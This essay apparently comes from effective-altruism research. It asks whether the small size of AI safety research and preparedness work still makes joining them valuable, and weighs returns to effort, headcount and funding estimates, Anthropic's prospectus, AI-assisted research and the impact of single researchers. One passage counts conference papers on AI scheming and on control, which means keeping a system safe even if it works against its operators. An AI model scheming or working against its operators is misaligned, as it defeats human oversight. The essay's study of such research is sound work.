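Young fields may not follow the logarithmic pattern. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of people in each discipline with the number of first-rate contributors. The logarithm fitted except in the early phases, where a square root seemed to fit better. If progress is *c*√R, the marginal gain is *c*/(2√R). When a field grows from 100 people to 10,000, the marginal gain falls tenfold under square-root returns and a hundredfold under logarithmic returns.

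If this holds for safety research, growth has reduced the value of joining by less than 1/R suggests, and the earliest researchers had less of an advantage over today's newcomers than they tend to suppose. But this is one study of two old disciplines, and Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when looking at new formulas, theorems and axioms instead.

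Some efforts achieve nothing below a minimum size. When COVID-19 appeared, a vaccine against it was completely neglected because nobody had spent anything on one. A commenter on Kwa's post observed that raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have bought almost no chance of vaccinating billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Early spending can still be valuable if it attracts the rest of the money, but here the money was obviously coming anyway. Another commenter assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could find no organisation to fund.

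Research groups can also be too small. According to *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014), which used survey data on German groups in three scientific fields, some groups would benefit from growth because their returns were still increasing. This finding is about teams rather than fields, but the number of people in a field limits how large its teams can be. The second or third person to work on the legal rights of digital beings might therefore achieve more than the first, because they can check the first person's arguments.

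Voting matters more for preparedness work. Suppose that a bill on AI needs 51 of 100 votes, and that without a certain campaigner it is equally likely to get any number from 41 to 60. If she wins over one legislator, the chance that the bill passes rises by 5 points, because she changes the result only if it would have got exactly 50 votes. Each further convert, up to the tenth, adds another 5 points. Her returns are constant because she knows the difficulty within a narrow range, whereas returns are logarithmic when the difficulty isn't known even to within a factor of ten. If a second bill would get only 20 to 39 votes without her, her first eleven converts on it would achieve nothing. She would do better to work on the first bill, even though the second has fewer supporters and is more neglected.

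Advocates of neglectedness have a general answer to this. Returns per dollar must eventually diminish, because nobody can save more lives than there are people or reduce the probability of extinction below zero. But returns may still increase over the first few million dollars or the first fifty people, and small fields are in that range.

### When other funders know something

Even perfectly logarithmic returns don't guarantee that neglected causes are good ones, because funders don't choose causes at random. A model posted on the EA Forum shows what difference this makes. Each cause has a perceived merit *p*, which a newcomer can judge, and an unknown merit *u*, which she can't. In terms of the three-factor formula, merit is scale multiplied by solvability. A cause with resources *r* has

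impact = (*p* + *u*) × ln *r*

so its marginal impact is (*p* + *u*)/*r*. The newcomer's estimates of merit are right on average, so she expects *u* to be zero. If funding has nothing to do with *u*, her best estimate of marginal impact is *p*/*r*, and neglectedness is exactly as useful as the formula implies.

Now suppose the funders can see *u* and share her goals. They move money towards whichever cause has the highest marginal impact until all the causes they fund have the same marginal impact. Here is an example with invented numbers.

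| | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived merit | 11 | 11 |
| Unknown merit | +9 | −9 |
| Resources | 1,000 | 100 |
| Marginal impact by the newcomer's estimate | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| True marginal impact | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The funders gave cause B a tenth of the money because it has a tenth of the merit. The newcomer's contribution would therefore do equal good in either cause, though B looks ten times better to her because it has less money. A cause with no funding at all would probably be worse than both, since informed funders must have had a reason to leave it alone. Real funders know some things that a newcomer doesn't and share some of her values, so neglectedness is still evidence of high marginal impact, but weaker evidence than 1/R implies.

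This applies most to capabilities research. AI companies know a great deal about which methods improve their models, and they profit from choosing well. If none of them is pursuing an approach, a newcomer should suspect that they have a good reason. They can be wrong, but she would need a specific reason to think so.

The model also suggests that counting resources is less useful than looking for causes that others neglect because they value the results less. Such a difference in values reduces funding regardless of merit, so it leaves good opportunities open. For example, a company gains little from research that mainly protects people who will never be its customers, and legislators gain few votes by protecting digital beings that don't exist yet. Someone who cares about those people or beings can take the neglect as a sign of good opportunities. It is a weaker sign when companies neglect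 a technique that would make their own products more reliable, because they would want that technique too.

People who replied to the model thought it overestimated other funders. A small budget for a charitable cause may mean only that nobody has looked at it, whereas a low price in a financial market usually means that many experts have judged the asset poor. After studying an obscure piece of preparedness work for a few months, a newcomer may be one of the best-informed people in the world on it. One commenter added that a study of a neglected subject teaches more than another study of a familiar one. The model's author replied that informed funders would also take this into account, and that information might be more valuable in a crowded field, where more people could act on it.

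### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Commenters in the same exchange also disagreed about economic data. One said that returns to research and development visibly diminish across science and industry, citing *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* divides the growth rate of various technologies by the effective number of researchers and finds that this measure of research productivity is falling nearly everywhere. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips is now more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. This amounts to a productivity decline of about 7 percent a year, according to a passage quoted by the Conversable Economist (2020).

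The model's author objected that these figures concern doublings. Chips now hold about a million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s, so each doubling adds about a million times as many. If returns to chip research are measured by the number of transistors added per researcher each year, he calculates that they have risen roughly 58,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why Bloom and colleagues' way of measuring progress should be the benchmark.

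Both calculations are correct. Which unit matters depends on what people want from the technology, and we can't determine that from the data. Returns to effort have diminished if each doubling of chip density gives users about the same benefit, but they have increased if each extra transistor does. For capabilities research, choosing a unit means deciding whether twice as much computing is twice as valuable. Safety research has a more natural unit, the probability of catastrophe, and because that can't fall below zero, returns must diminish at some point. But Bloom and colleagues measured growing industries, so we can't tell from their figures when that would happen.

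Some of the measured decline may also have nothing to do with ideas. Lehr (2026), an economist at the International Monetary Fund, estimates that a worsening allocation of research spending among American firms accounts for 32 percent of the slowdown in productivity growth. If that is right, part of the apparent shortage of good ideas reflects which firms have the money to pursue them. Newcomers to a crowded field could then still do well by taking up good projects that others passed over.

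### The case against using neglectedness at all

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' method, goes further and argues that neglectedness deserves little weight. The formula multiplies and divides by the same percentages, which the essay compares to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*. A commenter replied that the percentages, unlike the dragons, make the estimate easier. The essay also objects that the formula doesn't work when nobody is working on a problem, but a newcomer can avoid this by estimating the whole effect of her contribution directly.

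The essay's more serious argument concerns "clustered value" problems, where nearly all the benefit comes at the end. Its examples include eliminating a disease and making AI friendly, if any small error in the AI's design would still be disastrous. If such a problem needs exactly 10,000 researcher-years, each of those years is equally necessary, so early workers don't achieve more than later ones.

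The size of the field still matters because it affects how much sooner the solution arrives. Cotton-Barratt shows that if a field puts in R researcher-years during the year it would have succeeded, one extra year of work brings success forward by 1/R of a year. That is about nine hours with 1,000 people at work and about five weeks with ten. R depends on the size of the workforce at the end, not its size today. If AI systems do most of the safety research by then, one person's extra work now may bring the solution forward by only minutes. If the solution has to arrive before some dangerous AI system does, bringing it forward helps only if it would otherwise have come slightly too late.

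Expected growth in a field can be a reason to start early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer earlier work on existential risks. He expects more people to work on these risks later, and returns to diminish as they do. Nobody knows when a particular risk will arrive, and if it arrives soon, only the early work will have been done in time.

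*Against neglectedness* also questions whether people take the best tasks first. In a list of 76 British animal charities, it found four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which effective altruists widely regard as the most important near-term problem in that area. A sensible newcomer could therefore find excellent work in a field that already has plenty of people and money. One reply was that even people who choose at random will use up some of the best opportunities. This is true, but it lowers a newcomer's prospects only if she would have chosen better than they did.

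Earlier work can also make later work more valuable, because people can't take advantage of the easy tasks until someone has found out which ones they are. The essay suggests that this groundwork can take a lot of effort. It adds that returns should diminish more slowly in a large problem than in a small one. Building a system of global governance has vastly more parts than eliminating a single parasitic disease, so it would take more people to exhaust the good opportunities. Preparedness work may require something like such a system, so even a tenfold increase in staff might leave plenty to do.

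These points don't justify abandoning neglectedness. The essay's author accepted in the discussion that, all else equal, neglectedness will roughly track the value of joining a field. The essay is right that you can learn more from an hour spent finding out what a field needs than from its head count. A newcomer's own abilities may matter even more.

### Why people neglected safety research

The small size of safety research counts in its favour only to the extent that people stayed away for reasons unrelated to its merit. There were certainly some such reasons. Much of the benefit would go to people who aren't born yet and can't pay for it, and an ambitious academic had little to gain from a subject discussed mainly on internet forums.

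But some people probably stayed away because they couldn't see what to do. In 2007, a researcher who wanted to know whether an AI that modifies itself would keep its goals had no such AI to study. The field's small size was partly a sensible response to this lack of methods, and those who joined may have achieved less than one would expect from 1/R. Researchers can now test their ideas on capable models, so this reason for staying away has weakened. A field whose methods have recently improved can have good opportunities and few people to take them until informed funders catch up.

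The answer also differs within the field. AI companies have good information and a commercial motive to make today's models follow instructions, so any method they ignore is probably unpromising. They have a weaker motive to prepare for systems far more intelligent than people, especially where they would bear the cost and everyone would benefit, so neglect of that work is better evidence that it is undervalued. But the lack of a plan of attack is also most serious there, because nobody has such a system to experiment on. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* suggests looking for a problem on which one can imagine an angle of attack and also explain why others would ignore it, and an empty field does not provide either by itself.

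## How many people and how much money are at work now

Yudkowsky said in 2007 that almost no one was paying serious attention to the problem, and he was probably right. Someone who was around in 2015 recalls that even then, at most 30 people did research on existential risk from AI. In a field of 30, one newcomer adds over 3 percent to the total effort. There is no reliable figure for 2026, only several rough counts that disagree mainly because they count different people.

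### Safety research

Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field by counting organisation by organisation. In 2022 he estimated that it had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where one FTE is the work of one full-time person), 300 of them in technical research. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

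McAleese found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many people worked full time on safety. His technical list has 70 organisations, most of them tiny. Only eight have 20 people or more, and one of those, MATS, mainly trains new researchers.

Some readers thought the list left people out. An academic objected that it counts people at safety organisations and so misses university researchers who study safety without using the label, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes too. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, where McAleese has 30. A third noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years. In 2022 he showed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and he now shows more than 100 for that year. If later revisions follow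 the same pattern, the reader argued, the true number of technical researchers in 2025 was 900 to 1,200, which is 50 to 100 percent above the current figure.

The revision only partly supports that inference. McAleese replied that in his newer model he had given every organisation its present number of staff for every year since its founding, so DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. This inflates the past figures but isn't evidence about the present ones. He had also added organisations, however, and that does support the reader's suspicion.

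The AI companies are the largest gap in the headcount. They declined to give the columnist Parmy Olson any staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3 percent of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. These figures come from Olson's (2026) March column for Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, as reprinted in full by Mint under the title *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

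McAleese lists only 85 technical safety researchers at the first three companies and none at xAI. The two counts differ partly because Glass.ai included anyone who might be making AI safe for people to use. Its count of 373 includes staff who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, temporary fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose job is reducing risks from advanced AI. Anthropic may well be right, since many engineers do some safety work alongside other things, but it didn't publish its own count, which could have settled the matter.

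Publications suggest that a lot of safety work also happens outside both the companies and the safety organisations. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2 percent) as AI safety. The yearly number rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. The conferences also more than quadrupled in size, so safety's share of accepted papers rose by less, from 0.3 to 8.3 percent.

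A title and abstract don't always show what a paper is for. The researchers concede that the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as fairness or false statements by models, is fuzzy. They also left out a score for relevance to existential risk because language models judged it badly. The largest category is interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers. Only 34 papers deal with scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine with control, methods for keeping a system safe even if it works against its operators. These counts are low partly because much safety research appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, which the classification doesn't cover.

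Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. If each of the other 804 papers took one person half a year, which is a guess, they represent about 400 FTEs that McAleese's list would mostly miss. Many of these authors presumably want to fix the faults of today's models and aren't thinking about an intelligence explosion. As with biomedical research and ageing, an estimator may count their work as part of the field or as a reason to lower solvability, but shouldn't ignore it.

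McAleese's count also dates from September 2025, when he found technical staff growing by about 21 percent a year. Another year at that rate would raise the 600 to about 725. Glass.ai's figure adds nearly 300 people at the companies, and the outside authors add perhaps 400 more, for a total of around 1,400. These additions overlap and each is uncertain, so a reasonable estimate for safety research in late 2026 is 1,000 to 2,000 FTEs.

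The number could rise quickly. By a rough estimate from the spring, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety during 2026. If a fifth of them found full-time research posts, that would add 400 to 500 people in a year. But organisations are short of senior researchers to supervise newcomers and look mainly for people who can already work without supervision, so many fellows may not find a post.

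### Preparedness work

The non-technical half of McAleese's count lists 45 organisations with 489 people. The European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law, has 50 of those people, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has 40.

This list probably overcounts. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which it lists with 25 people, said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was about governing transformative AI, and expected the same of other broad institutes. But a reader pointed to a huge social-science literature on AI governance that the list leaves out. McAleese notes that the number of researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, though some of them will have adopted the label without changing their work much.

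A total of 500 people could also include almost nobody working on a particular question. None of the list's categories covers the legal rights of digital beings or the governance of space, which MacAskill and Moorhouse considered very neglected. Only two of the 2,328 conference papers are about the welfare of AI systems, although lawyers and philosophers would seldom submit their work to a machine-learning conference.

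Some preparedness work is hard to count because people do it as part of another job. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls for more effort to hold AI companies to account and says a "modest amount of effort" has already achieved a lot. McAleese lists two organisations that do this, a one-person watchdog and a five-person group that supports whistleblowers. But Wiblin also has in mind investigative journalists and employees who object to what their own company does, and a list of organisations would not include them.

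Counts of people in the field can also combine those working toward opposing policies, which makes the effort on either side look larger than it is. According to Wiblin, Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law under which the US government could halt the training of a model only by proving its case to a judge, and any order would lapse after 45 days. He thinks this would make a dangerous company very hard to stop, but Anthropic's policy staff presumably think the bill would improve matters. McAleese's count includes ten governance staff each at OpenAI and DeepMind, alongside campaigners who want to restrain those companies.

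### Money for safety and preparedness

Itemised grants for AI safety and governance from 2005 to mid-2026 total about $764 million. About $335 million of that has come since the start of 2024, or roughly $134 million a year. Open Philanthropy was the dominant funder for most of the period. Governments overtook philanthropists around 2023, and the largest of the newer sources are AISI ($159 million) and ARIA ($74 million), a British agency that funds speculative research. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

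Relatively little of the grant money has gone directly to research. In 2023, technical safety received about $25 million in itemised grants and governance about $18 million. The largest share over the whole period, $326 million, went to infrastructure such as fellowships, regranting funds and government programmes. These figures leave out pledges and spending that donors report only as totals, so actual spending is higher.

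On 80,000 Hours' scale, $134 million a year and 1,100 people each give a neglectedness score of just under 6. AI companies don't publish what they spend on their own safety research, and the money figure omits it, so the matching scores are weaker evidence than they appear.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for selling shares to the public, was filed on 26 October and discloses a little about the company's spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. At that rate, if 1 percent of this spending went to safety research, it would come to about $120 million a year, nearly as much as all the documented grants. If 10 percent did, it would come to $1.2 billion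 a year, and the neglectedness score would drop to about 4.

Nobody outside the company can say which is closer, and a company's promises are also a poor guide. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new team working on the safety of superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team within a year, according to Mint. A donor should therefore allow that safety research may have ten times as much money as the published grants suggest. This applies less to preparedness work, which needs little computing power and which AI companies have less reason to fund, at least when it might restrain them.

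### Capabilities research

Capabilities research is crowded. Glass.ai's count of 11,000 employees at four companies includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants, so it overstates the number of researchers there. But it also leaves out Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese laboratories and every university, and it may be out of date. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve months, which implies at least 5,000 employees at Anthropic alone. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's headcount had grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024.

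People most readily quote the roughly $725 billion of capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026. These firms are buying chips, buildings and power partly to develop new AI models, but much of the spending is for running finished models, search, advertising and cloud services for other businesses. They also rent capacity to AI companies. Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing, so adding its bill to the $725 billion counts some of the same machines twice.

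Anthropic's own accounts are better evidence of what research costs. Of the $8.95 billion it spent on computing in the first half of 2026, it used at most 27 percent to serve paying customers, and Tom's Hardware attributes 66 percent or more to training, research and internal use. That larger share, about $33 million a day, includes computing for safety research and for sales staff who write emails with Claude. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much in four days as the documented grants for safety and governance provide in a year.

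Even counting only Anthropic's money, capabilities research has a neglectedness score just under 2, about four points below safety and preparedness. To do as much good per dollar, its combined scale and solvability would have to be roughly a hundred times greater than theirs. Someone who thinks, as I. J. Good did, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early might accept that they are.

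One reader estimated that capabilities staff grow by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21 percent for technical safety. If so, safety researchers are a shrinking minority even though there are more of them each year. Olson likens the investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful. Comparisons like this show what the companies value, but they don't measure neglectedness as the formula defines it. If capabilities staff double and nothing else changes, a newcomer still adds the same percentage to the safety effort. The ratio of capabilities to safety work matters only indirectly, because more capabilities research may create new safety problems or leave less time to solve the old ones. Either would reduce the share of the problem that a doubling of safety research could solve.

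### What growth has done to a newcomer's share

Under logarithmic returns, marginal impact is inversely proportional to the resources already at work. When the field grew from 400 people to 1,100, the impact of adding one more person therefore fell by a factor of about 2.75, if scale and solvability stayed the same. That is a loss of 0.9 points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

But the result depends heavily on what one counts.

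| Measure of effort | 2022 | 2025 | A newcomer counts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and non-technical staff | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 times less |
| Technical staff only | 300 | 600 | 2 times less |
| Non-technical staff only | 100 | 500 | 5 times less |
| Staff on the 2025 list, by founding date of their organisation | 680 | 1,093 | 1.6 times less |
| Safety papers at three conferences, per year | 48 | 744 | 15.5 times less |

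The fourth row is a check on how much of the apparent growth comes from better counting. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 680 of the people on McAleese's newer list, counting three that have since closed. If none of these organisations had changed in size, the field would have grown only 1.6-fold. But some of them certainly grew, Anthropic most of all, and the count of 400 certainly missed some people, so a newcomer's share has probably fallen by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.75.

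The fivefold figure for non-technical work looks especially doubtful. Organisations founded by 2022 employ 294 of the 489 people on that list, nearly three times the 100 McAleese counted in 2022. For someone choosing between safety research and preparedness work, these counts aren't good evidence that preparedness work has lost more of its appeal.

The number of conference papers, however, rose much faster than the number of staff, because most of the growth came from people who don't work at safety organisations. If that work addresses the same problem, the field has become crowded much more quickly than one would infer from McAleese's numbers. Someone who wants to study adversarial robustness or interpretability, where there are hundreds of papers, should give this row some weight. It is weak evidence about control or scheming, which have a few dozen papers between them.

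### Whether scale and solvability stayed the same

The product of scale and solvability would have to rise 2.75-fold to offset a 2.75-fold fall in neglectedness. That could easily happen. Suppose someone thought in 2022 that an intelligence explosion had a 10 percent chance of ever happening, and by 2025 had raised that to 27.5 percent because of what AI systems could do by then. By her estimate, solving the problem would now prevent 2.75 times as much expected harm. If solvability hadn't changed, a newcomer would matter as much as before.

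This works only if she changed her mind about *whether* an explosion will happen. Many people who worried about AI in 2022 already thought it likely, and the following years mostly persuaded them that it would come sooner. A solution is worth about as much to them as it was in 2022, so the increase in attention and alarm is no reason for them to raise their estimate of scale. An earlier date does affect how much work will be done before the explosion, as discussed below.

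Solvability has probably risen for technical safety research, now that researchers have capable models to experiment on, but the shortage of senior researchers lowers it. If the second thousand people are mostly beginners without enough experienced people to guide them, doubling the field will solve less than the usual estimates assume.

More governments now have staff whose job is to listen to advice about AI, so a good preparedness proposal is more likely to be read. But companies with billions at stake also have more reason to oppose it. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and the answer surely differs between proposals.

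Readers of McAleese's analysis also argued about whether 1,100 people is a small number. McAleese collected comparisons with ChatGPT's help, so the figures are unreliable. They include about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme, 3,000 for the Human Genome Project, 2,000 researchers for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and one, Isaac Newton, for the law of universal gravitation. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A critic replied that having too few people is much worse than having too many. Both claims can be true, but a newcomer can't use either to estimate how much she would contribute.

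### AI systems that do research

A head count understates effort if AI systems do part of the work. Rai reports the following from Anthropic's prospectus, which the company wrote to attract investors. In April 2026, the value of Claude's work inside the company, at the prices customers pay, exceeded the monthly cost of its employees, excluding their shares, for the first time. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September. In September, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code. Engineers also use it to run experiments and to automate evaluations and safety audits.

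A 250-fold rise in eight months means a doubling every month. If growth was steady, by September the value of this usage was around 30 times what it had been when it overtook the payroll in April. This doesn't mean Claude did 30 times as much research as the staff, because the list price is several times what it costs Anthropic to run the model, and the total includes use in sales and operations. People also use far more of something when it becomes cheap, including for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The company counts 45 times more code per engineer than in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

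AI labour could greatly increase the total effort without reducing the value of one more person. If 1,100 people each get ten times as much done with the help of AI, the field does the work of 11,000 unaided people, but a newcomer also gets ten times as much done, so she still adds one part in 1,100. If AI systems instead contribute the same extra work on their own, in response to spending on computing, and she can't direct them any better than the existing staff can, she adds only her own work, one part in 11,000.

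In 2026 the first picture seems closer to the truth, since people still choose the questions and judge the results. The second becomes more accurate as AI systems take over those tasks too. Newcomers to capabilities research are affected soonest, because the companies have strong reasons to automate that work first. Safety researchers could benefit from the same tools if someone pays for the computing. Much preparedness work depends on personal trust, legal authority or a seat in a negotiation, so it is likely to stay with people for longer.

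### Effort that comes later

Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra person-year depends on the total effort up to the moment when a solution has to be ready, including work that nobody has done yet. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 25 percent a year, it will put in about 2,500 person-years over two years and about 36,600 over ten. An extra person-year therefore adds almost fifteen times as much, relative to the total, if the solution has to be ready in two years rather than ten. A person's view of when an intelligence explosion will come thus affects the estimate far more than the field's growth from 400 to 1,100 people does.

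This calculation assumes that a year of work is equally useful whenever it takes place. Toby Ord questioned that assumption in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). One reason to wait is that people can't see clearly what form a distant risk will take, so they may spend years on the wrong version of the problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's history illustrates this. For years it studied the mathematics of idealised reasoning agents, while the field turned to large neural networks, which nobody had designed on those principles. McAleese lists it as a technical organisation with ten people until 2024 and an advocacy organisation with five from then on. Some of its early research may still prove useful, but someone who started in 2022 could study the kind of system that companies went on to build.

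Ord's other considerations mostly favour starting early. The course of a field or technology is easier to set before people have invested heavily in one direction. Someone who improves her own skills early has more years to use them. Efforts to grow the field also achieve more when the recruits have time to contribute and to recruit others. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning each step must wait for the one before. If ten experiments must be done in order and each takes a year, a thousand people who arrive in the last year can't complete the sequence.

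Ord concluded from this in 2014 that people should give more attention over the next decade to setting the course, improving themselves and building the field, and leave more of the direct research on particular risks until later. He expected the task to last for decades, and the first of them is now over. Someone who now expects an intelligence explosion within three years has little reason to spend a year recruiting students who need two more years of training. By Ord's reasoning, she should probably do direct work, since the danger is close enough to see fairly well. If she expects it in twenty years, building the field may still be the better choice.

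If AI systems will soon carry out thousands of experiments at once, there is little benefit in running an experiment now that anyone could run next year. Early work keeps its value better when it takes a long time and can't be split into parallel tasks, such as a study that has to follow a model's users for two years, or a treaty that governments must draft, negotiate and ratify in turn. Work that influences later research also keeps its value better. For example, an institution's early decisions about what AI systems may do unsupervised could determine which research those systems later carry out.

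## How much one researcher or a small group can change

Estimating a researcher's impact by dividing one by the size of the field treats everyone in it as interchangeable. In a field of 1,100, each person counts as 1/1,100 of the effort, whether she runs routine tests or invents a method that everyone else uses. Advocates of working on the intelligence explosion usually have someone like the inventor in mind. Her effect could be hundreds of times larger than her share of the field, or it could only look that large because she got credit for something others were about to do.

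### Unequal output

Research output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce a large share of it. According to Lotka's law, the number of authors who write *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 people who write one paper, about 25 write two, 11 write three and one writes ten.

Suppose a field follows this law exactly, and 10,000 authors write one paper each while the most prolific author writes 100. The field then has about 16,350 authors and 51,900 papers. The most prolific 1 percent, about 164 people, write 19 percent of the papers. In a field a hundred times larger, the most prolific author would write 1,000 papers, and the top 1 percent would write 38 percent of the total. Authors in the smaller field write 3.2 papers on average, but 61 percent write only one, so even a newcomer whose expected output is 3.2 papers will probably write far fewer.

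Other kinds of success are even more unequal. According to Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*, the top 0.5 percent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for over two thirds of the total market value of the companies it has funded. Among cooks and mail carriers, by contrast, the top 1 percent account for less than 4 percent of output. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an 80,000 Hours summary of the same review, Todd concludes that such differences can be very important but that people often oversell them.

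Researchers also dispute the exact shape of the distribution. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, argue that the evidence doesn't support a power law in job performance. Several other curves also have long upper tails, and they can imply quite different numbers of extreme performers. The choice of curve matters when estimating how often a researcher is worth a thousand others, because there are too few such people to find out by counting them.

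These figures also don't measure how much the world would lose if the person had done something else. Any number of people can cite the same paper, so if everyone cites the slightly better of two, a small difference in quality becomes an enormous difference in citations. Without the better paper, they would just cite the other one. Luck also exaggerates differences. A founder whose company is worth a thousand times more than another's may have made somewhat better decisions and happened to meet the right customer in the first month.

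### What the pay of AI researchers shows

Companies have a stronger incentive than people who study citations to find out which researchers make a difference. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals, and The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old had accepted an offer of about $250 million over four years. Offers like this are good evidence that executives in capabilities research don't regard researchers as interchangeable.

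A reported pay package of $250 million is limited evidence that a researcher is a thousand times more productive than his colleagues. Suppose a company spends $60 billion a year on AI. If he makes that spending just over 0.1 percent more productive, he is worth $62.5 million a year to the company, a quarter of the package. His pay is so high mainly because he directs so much money. At a small institute, the same person would have far less effect with the same ideas.

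A company may also pay a researcher for something that adds little to the world's progress. It gains if he brings knowledge of a rival's methods, or simply if the rival loses him, but the field has no more researchers than before. When several companies bid, the winner is often the one that most overestimates his value. Anthropic's high revenue per employee is flawed evidence of one researcher's impact for a different reason, because it is an average and includes the return on computing power and years of earlier work.

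Pay is an even weaker indicator of impact in safety research and preparedness work. The people who would benefit from a treaty in thirty years aren't bidding to hire the lawyer who could draft it, so her salary could be modest even if her effect were large.

### Discoveries that others would have made

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that most scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that several people make them independently or would have done so. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples, of which 179 involved two discoverers and the rest three or more. They could count only cases in which somebody had noticed the duplication. Merton thought many apparently single discoveries were multiples cut short, because scientists usually stop looking for an answer when they hear that someone else has found it.

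Merton still thought genius mattered. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently, but it took 30 of them to match him. Merton saw a great scientist as someone who does the work of many others. She could speed up a whole field considerably, but most of her discoveries would eventually be made without her.

Structural biology offers a more systematic test, because researchers deposit protein structures in a shared database that records when teams were racing for the same one. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to compare the winners and losers of such races. The losers were only about 2.5 percent less likely to publish, though they received roughly 20 percent fewer citations. When a loser publishes the same structure soon after the winner, the winner's real contribution is making it available sooner. However, protein structures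 are unusually well-defined targets, and two teams are much less likely to come up with the same vague idea about how to supervise an AI.

Duplication should also be rarer in small fields. Suppose a researcher's colleagues would independently make a given discovery twice, on average, in the next five years. The chance that none of them makes it is then *e*⁻², or 14 percent. In a field a tenth of the size, they would make it 0.2 times on average, and the chance that none of them does would be 82 percent. This is a second advantage of neglected fields, besides the easy tasks left undone. Someone else is less likely to find a new idea about control, which few papers cover, than one about interpretability, which hundreds cover. But if everyone in a small field has read the same few papers, their ideas will be less independent than the calculation assumes.

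In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 academic superstars in the life sciences who had died early and suddenly. After the deaths, the co-authors' rate of publication, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent compared with similar scientists whose star co-author had lived, and it didn't recover. So the stars had been making their co-authors more productive, and other people didn't fully replace that contribution.

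A 2019 study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked at whole subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Former collaborators published less in these subfields, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more, and within about five years their extra papers had made up for the collaborators' decline. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the stars while they were alive.

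The two findings are consistent, since a leading scientist can greatly change who works in a subfield and which ideas they pursue while changing its total output much less. The studies don't show what happens when a founder is missing from the start, because all of these scientists had already built up their subfields. They also concern established biomedical research, where thousands of outsiders are ready to move in, whereas preparedness work on the legal rights of digital beings has almost nobody to take over.

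### Small teams and lone geniuses

Yudkowsky once thought that a small organisation might build human-level AI before a government or a large company did. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that making a star is hard because it would take an enormous amount of hydrogen, whereas building a mind may seem hard only because we are confused about how to begin. If so, a project needs bright people with the freedom to think, and adding staff helps little. He thought governments did badly at this because they demand progress reports and put senior people in charge, some of whom gained their seniority through many years of failed attempts to build AI.

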